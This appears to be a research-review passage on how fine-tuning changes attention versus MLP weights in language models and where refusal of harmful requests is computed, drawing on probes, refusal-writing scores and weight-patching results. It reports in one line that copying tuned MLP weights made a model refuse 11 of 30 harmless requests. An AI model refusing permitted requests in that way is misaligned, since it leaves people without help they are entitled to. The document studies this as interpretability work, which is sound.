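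Other comparisons use reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, which only partly resembles preference tuning. Their results differ on how many weights change. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that about 20 per cent of weights moved by more than 0.00001 under reinforcement learning and 93 per cent under supervised training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares versions of Qwen3-14B trained from the same base and reports that about 98 per cent of weights changed under both methods.

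I would not rely much on the 98 per cent figure. Three separately trained models all show changes in exactly 55.23 per cent of the normalisation weights, and their other totals are nearly identical. Independent training runs are unlikely to produce such a match. The measurement may instead reflect a difference that all three share, for instance because the comparison used a different base checkpoint from the one training started from.

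Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of training use attention heads differently. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that supervised training produced a small set of heads that were both necessary and sufficient for the new task, while reinforcement learning spread the change over many heads. At its best score on the new task, the reinforcement-learning model also kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than the supervised model did. These measurements cover how the change is distributed among heads, so attention's total share of the change could be the same in both cases.

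Reinforcement learning seems to change much the same matrices whether or not the model has been through an extra stage of training beforehand. *PRISM* (2026) counts the weights that changed by more than 1 per cent in each type of matrix, and the fractions differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between models with and without that stage. If DPO behaves the same way, the supervised stage before it would not much affect how its changes are spread over the modules.

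A limited search found no study that trained one model separately on supervised and preference data and then compared attention with the MLPs. The two models from the *Olmo 3* experiment would be enough for a first attempt, because they started from the same weights and were trained on the same preferred answers. Subtracting the starting weights from each model would show whether DPO changed the attention weights more, relative to the MLP weights, than supervised training did. Restoring one module at a time to its starting weights would then show whether that difference affected the models' behavior.

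## Where refusal is written after tuning

Refusing harmful requests is one of the few behaviours that researchers have studied both by measuring each module's outputs and by copying its tuned weights into an untuned model. In tuned models, MLPs push the next word towards a refusal much more strongly than attention does, and more strongly than they did before tuning. These output measurements don't directly show which weights carry the change, but a small weight-copying experiment also suggests that the MLPs carry more of it than attention does.

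### The refusal-writing score

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, start from two lists of eight tokens. One contains typical openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the other contains openings of a helpful answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". They take the residual stream h partway through the model, apply the final normalisation and the output projection as if no layers remained, and compute

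E(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

Here z_r and z_c are the logits of the refusal and compliance tokens. E is the log of the ratio between the two lists' total probabilities, so a value of 2.3 means a refusal token is ten times as likely as a compliance token.

A module's refusal-writing score is how much E rises when the module adds its output. To test whether the module responds specifically to harm, Weng and colleagues compute a selective score, which is the average refusal-writing score over harmful requests minus the average over benign ones. If an MLP raises E by 3 on harmful requests and by 0.5 on benign ones, its selective score is 2.5. An MLP that raised E equally on both, for example by making every answer more likely to begin with "I", would have a selective score of zero.

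If every prompt ends with the same token, the starting vector at that token is also the same, so the selective scores of all the attention modules and MLPs sum to the difference in E at the end of the model. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with its normal chat format, the MLPs contributed 12.32 and attention contributed −0.05.

This accounting counts only what the output projection can read. An attention head might add a strong refusal signal in another form and score zero, while the whole score would go to the MLP that later converted the signal into words. This limitation affects how to interpret results from six reasoning models, in which MLP refusal writing stayed weak during reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the visible answer. A low score during reasoning doesn't show that refusal was still undetermined, because "Sorry" is rarely a likely next word in the middle of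 a chain of reasoning.

The scores also depend on the choice of words. Weng and colleagues tried four vocabularies on three models, and the MLPs outscored attention in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-8B with lists of eight tokens drawn from the model's own answers, where the MLPs scored 7.16 and attention scored 7.73. With the main word lists, the same model's MLPs scored 16.73 and its attention scored −1.94.

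### Detection in attention and writing in MLPs

To measure detection separately, Weng and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful from benign requests using the vector that a single module adds. They used 100 pairs of requests with closely matched wording, 70 for training and 30 for testing. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one.

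Averaged over layers, the probes did better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs in all 36 models (18 base models and their tuned versions). Adding the outputs of early attention modules to the residual stream also made the two kinds of request easier to separate there, while adding MLP outputs made almost no difference.

This test favours attention. Weng and colleagues measured at one token near the start of the answer, and only attention can bring information about the request to that token. MLPs might have detected the harm earlier, at the words of the request, and attention might then have moved the result. The probes show where the information arrives, but the model may have computed it elsewhere.

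An intervention by Weng and colleagues links the two stages. They ran tuned models on benign requests but, at a few layers, inserted attention outputs from matched harmful requests. In Gemma-4-12B, this raised the refusal rate on benign requests from 14% to 58%. When they also reset certain later MLP outputs to their original values, the rate fell to 16%. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding rates were 11%, 39% and 14%. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, inserting the attention outputs left the rate unchanged at 29%.

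As a control, resetting attention outputs in the same later layers worked much less well than resetting the MLPs. On held-out requests in three models, resetting the MLPs removed 27 to 83 per cent of the shift in E, while resetting attention removed at most 19 per cent and made the shift larger in two models. The exact choice of MLP layers mattered less. Resetting randomly chosen later MLPs removed 30 to 74 per cent of the shift towards refusal, compared with 64 to 82 per cent for the selected ones.

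### Six pairs with identical input

In the main comparison of 18 base and tuned models, the MLPs' total refusal writing rose after tuning in every pair, and attention's total rose in 12 pairs. The probes' AUC did not rise systematically. Weng and colleagues conclude that base models can already recognise harm and that tuning mainly strengthens the writing of refusals.

But the base and tuned versions of each model did not receive the same input. Weng and colleagues gave the tuned models each request in their chat format and measured them just before the answer. They measured the base models at the last token of the request, where a base model may well be about to continue the request instead of answering it. A base model's low refusal score could therefore reflect the prompt as much as the weights.

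Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on six pairs with plain text. Both versions in each pair received the same request under the label "User request", followed by the label "Assistant response" and a colon. They checked that the token sequences were identical and measured both versions at that final colon. Any remaining difference must come from somewhere in the model's weights.

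| Model pair | MLP refusal writing, base | Tuned | Share in last quarter of layers, base (%) | Tuned (%) | Depth of peak, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.11 | 6.17 | 25 | 23 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.89 | 14.65 | 72 | 79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 | 1.06 | 33 | 22 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.67 | 4.68 | 50 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.99 | 5.58 | 21 | 61 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
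| Gemma-4-12B | −1.72 | 7.83 | 20 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

(The share counts only layers with a positive score. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.)

MLP refusal writing was stronger after tuning in all six pairs. If tuning were equally likely to raise or lower it, all six would rise by chance once in 64 times. The increase was close to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-12B but only 0.4 in Qwen3.5-9B, where it multiplies the odds of a refusal token by about 1.5. Weng and colleagues give no margins of error for these totals, so the two smallest increases are less certain than the others.

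With plain text, tuning did not shift the position of the writing consistently. The share in the last quarter of the layers rose in two of the six pairs and fell in four, whereas in the main comparison the median share rose from 23 to 64 per cent. The peak moved later in the three Gemma pairs, moved earlier in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and did not move in Qwen2.5-7B. The late concentration therefore seems to depend on the text that cues the response. The cue also affects the amount of writing, since the tuned Llama scored 6.17 with plain text, half its score in its chat format.

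Weng and colleagues report only the MLP scores for this control, so it doesn't show whether attention's refusal writing also rose when the inputs were the same.

### Stronger output from unchanged weights

After tuning, an MLP may receive a different vector for the same prompt because earlier modules have changed. Suppose a neuron's gate and up weights both respond to a harmfulness signal of strength s. In a Llama MLP, the neuron's activation is swish(s) × s. If the tuned earlier modules raise s from 3 to 6, the activation rises from 8.6 to 35.9. The neuron's output grows about fourfold, although none of its own weights have changed.

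The probes would probably miss this kind of change. AUC depends only on how the requests rank, so doubling the signal for every request would leave the AUC unchanged. The warning signal from attention could therefore become much stronger after tuning without improving its AUC.

The score also depends on each model's own final normalisation and output projection, so if tuning altered these, an identical MLP output could receive a different score. The interventions don't show which weights tuning changed either, because, like the patching in the DPO toxicity studies, they replace outputs rather than weights.

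### Safety training and MLP weights

An older study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), examined the weights of a model with six blocks and about three million parameters, trained on an artificial language. Each prompt named operations to perform on a string of symbols, and certain combinations counted as unsafe. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe prompts with a fixed "null" token. The study compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unsafe answer.

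They concentrated on the first MLP matrix in the last two blocks and subtracted its weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. Written in singular directions, the update ΔW adds

ΔW a = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

to the matrix's output for an input a. The products σᵢ(vᵢ · a) were close to zero for safe prompts and larger for unsafe ones, particularly after DPO. The update had therefore changed the MLP's response to unsafe prompts while leaving its response to safe ones nearly the same. Something earlier in the model must already have made the two kinds of input different, which is consistent with the detection results of Weng and colleagues.

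Jain and colleagues also found that the output directions uᵢ lay mostly outside the space that the original matrix could write to. The matrix's shape explains much of this, because a matrix that turns 192 numbers into 768 can reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions. A random direction would have about three-quarters of its squared length outside that space. But the safety updates lay further outside it than the updates from ordinary instruction training, so the shape can't explain all of it. Scaling up the update from supervised safety training also made that model harder to jailbreak without harming its answers to safe prompts.

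This is evidence that safety training can make targeted changes to MLP weights. It is only weak evidence about what share of the changes the MLPs carry, because Jain and colleagues did not analyse the attention weights. They found similar output directions in Llama-2-7B, but Meta has not released a version with only instruction tuning, so this comparison mixes instruction tuning with safety training.

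Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, show that changes in the MLPs can be enough to make a model safer. They applied DPO to Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models but trained only factors that rescale the activations of MLP neurons. Copying the activations of 20,000 neurons, 3 to 6 per cent of the total, into the pre-DPO models recovered over 90 per cent of DPO's safety performance. Random neurons from the same layers had no such effect. Because attention was frozen, the experiment doesn't show how DPO would have changed it.

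### Copying attention or MLP weights

Weight patching can locate the change. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) patched whole modules in two pairs of models. RealSafe-R1-7B is a safety-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and saferlhf_ultra_sft is a safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. From each of three sets of harmful requests, the study used 30 that the tuned model refused and the untuned one answered. The untuned model therefore starts at 0 refusals on each set, and copying all the tuned model's weights into it would bring it to 30.

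| Model pair | Requests | Refusals with tuned attention weights | Refusals with tuned MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe / DeepSeek | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| RealSafe / DeepSeek | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| RealSafe / DeepSeek | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| saferlhf / Llama | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| saferlhf / Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| saferlhf / Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

MLP weights brought back at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. In the RealSafe pair, the MLP weights also brought back mistaken refusals of 11 out of 30 harmless requests, while the attention weights brought back none.

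The comparison is uneven because the MLPs contain far more weights than the attention layers. The tuned MLPs also don't account for every refusal, since the Llama model with tuned MLPs refused only 4 of the 30 requests on SGXSTest. The other 26 refusals must depend on tuned attention weights working together with the tuned MLPs, or on the embeddings and other weights that neither copy included. Other researchers have found that refusal depends heavily on a few attention heads, which is compatible with these results if the heads pass on a signal that tuned MLPs produce or use.

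Zong and colleagues then copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers. Copying layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals in all six combinations of model pair and request set. In the Llama pair, copying both attention and MLP weights in the first half of the network restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three sets, compared with 0, 2 and 0 for the second half. Weng and colleagues found that refusal writing in Meta's tuned Llama-3.1-8B peaked later, around layer 18, with plain text. The two studies used different tuned versions of Llama, and the results for the two halves were much closer in the RealSafe model. Still, the Llama results suggest that the weights responsible for refusals can come well before the layers that write them, much as early neurons supplied the signal for instruction following in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

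Combining the two methods would test this directly. In each of the six pairs, one could copy only the tuned MLP weights into the base model, run it on the same plain text and recompute the refusal-writing score, then repeat the test with an equal number of tuned attention weights. If the MLP copy raised the score to the tuned level, the new MLP weights would be sufficient for the stronger writing. If only the attention copy did, the MLPs would be writing more because their input from attention had changed.
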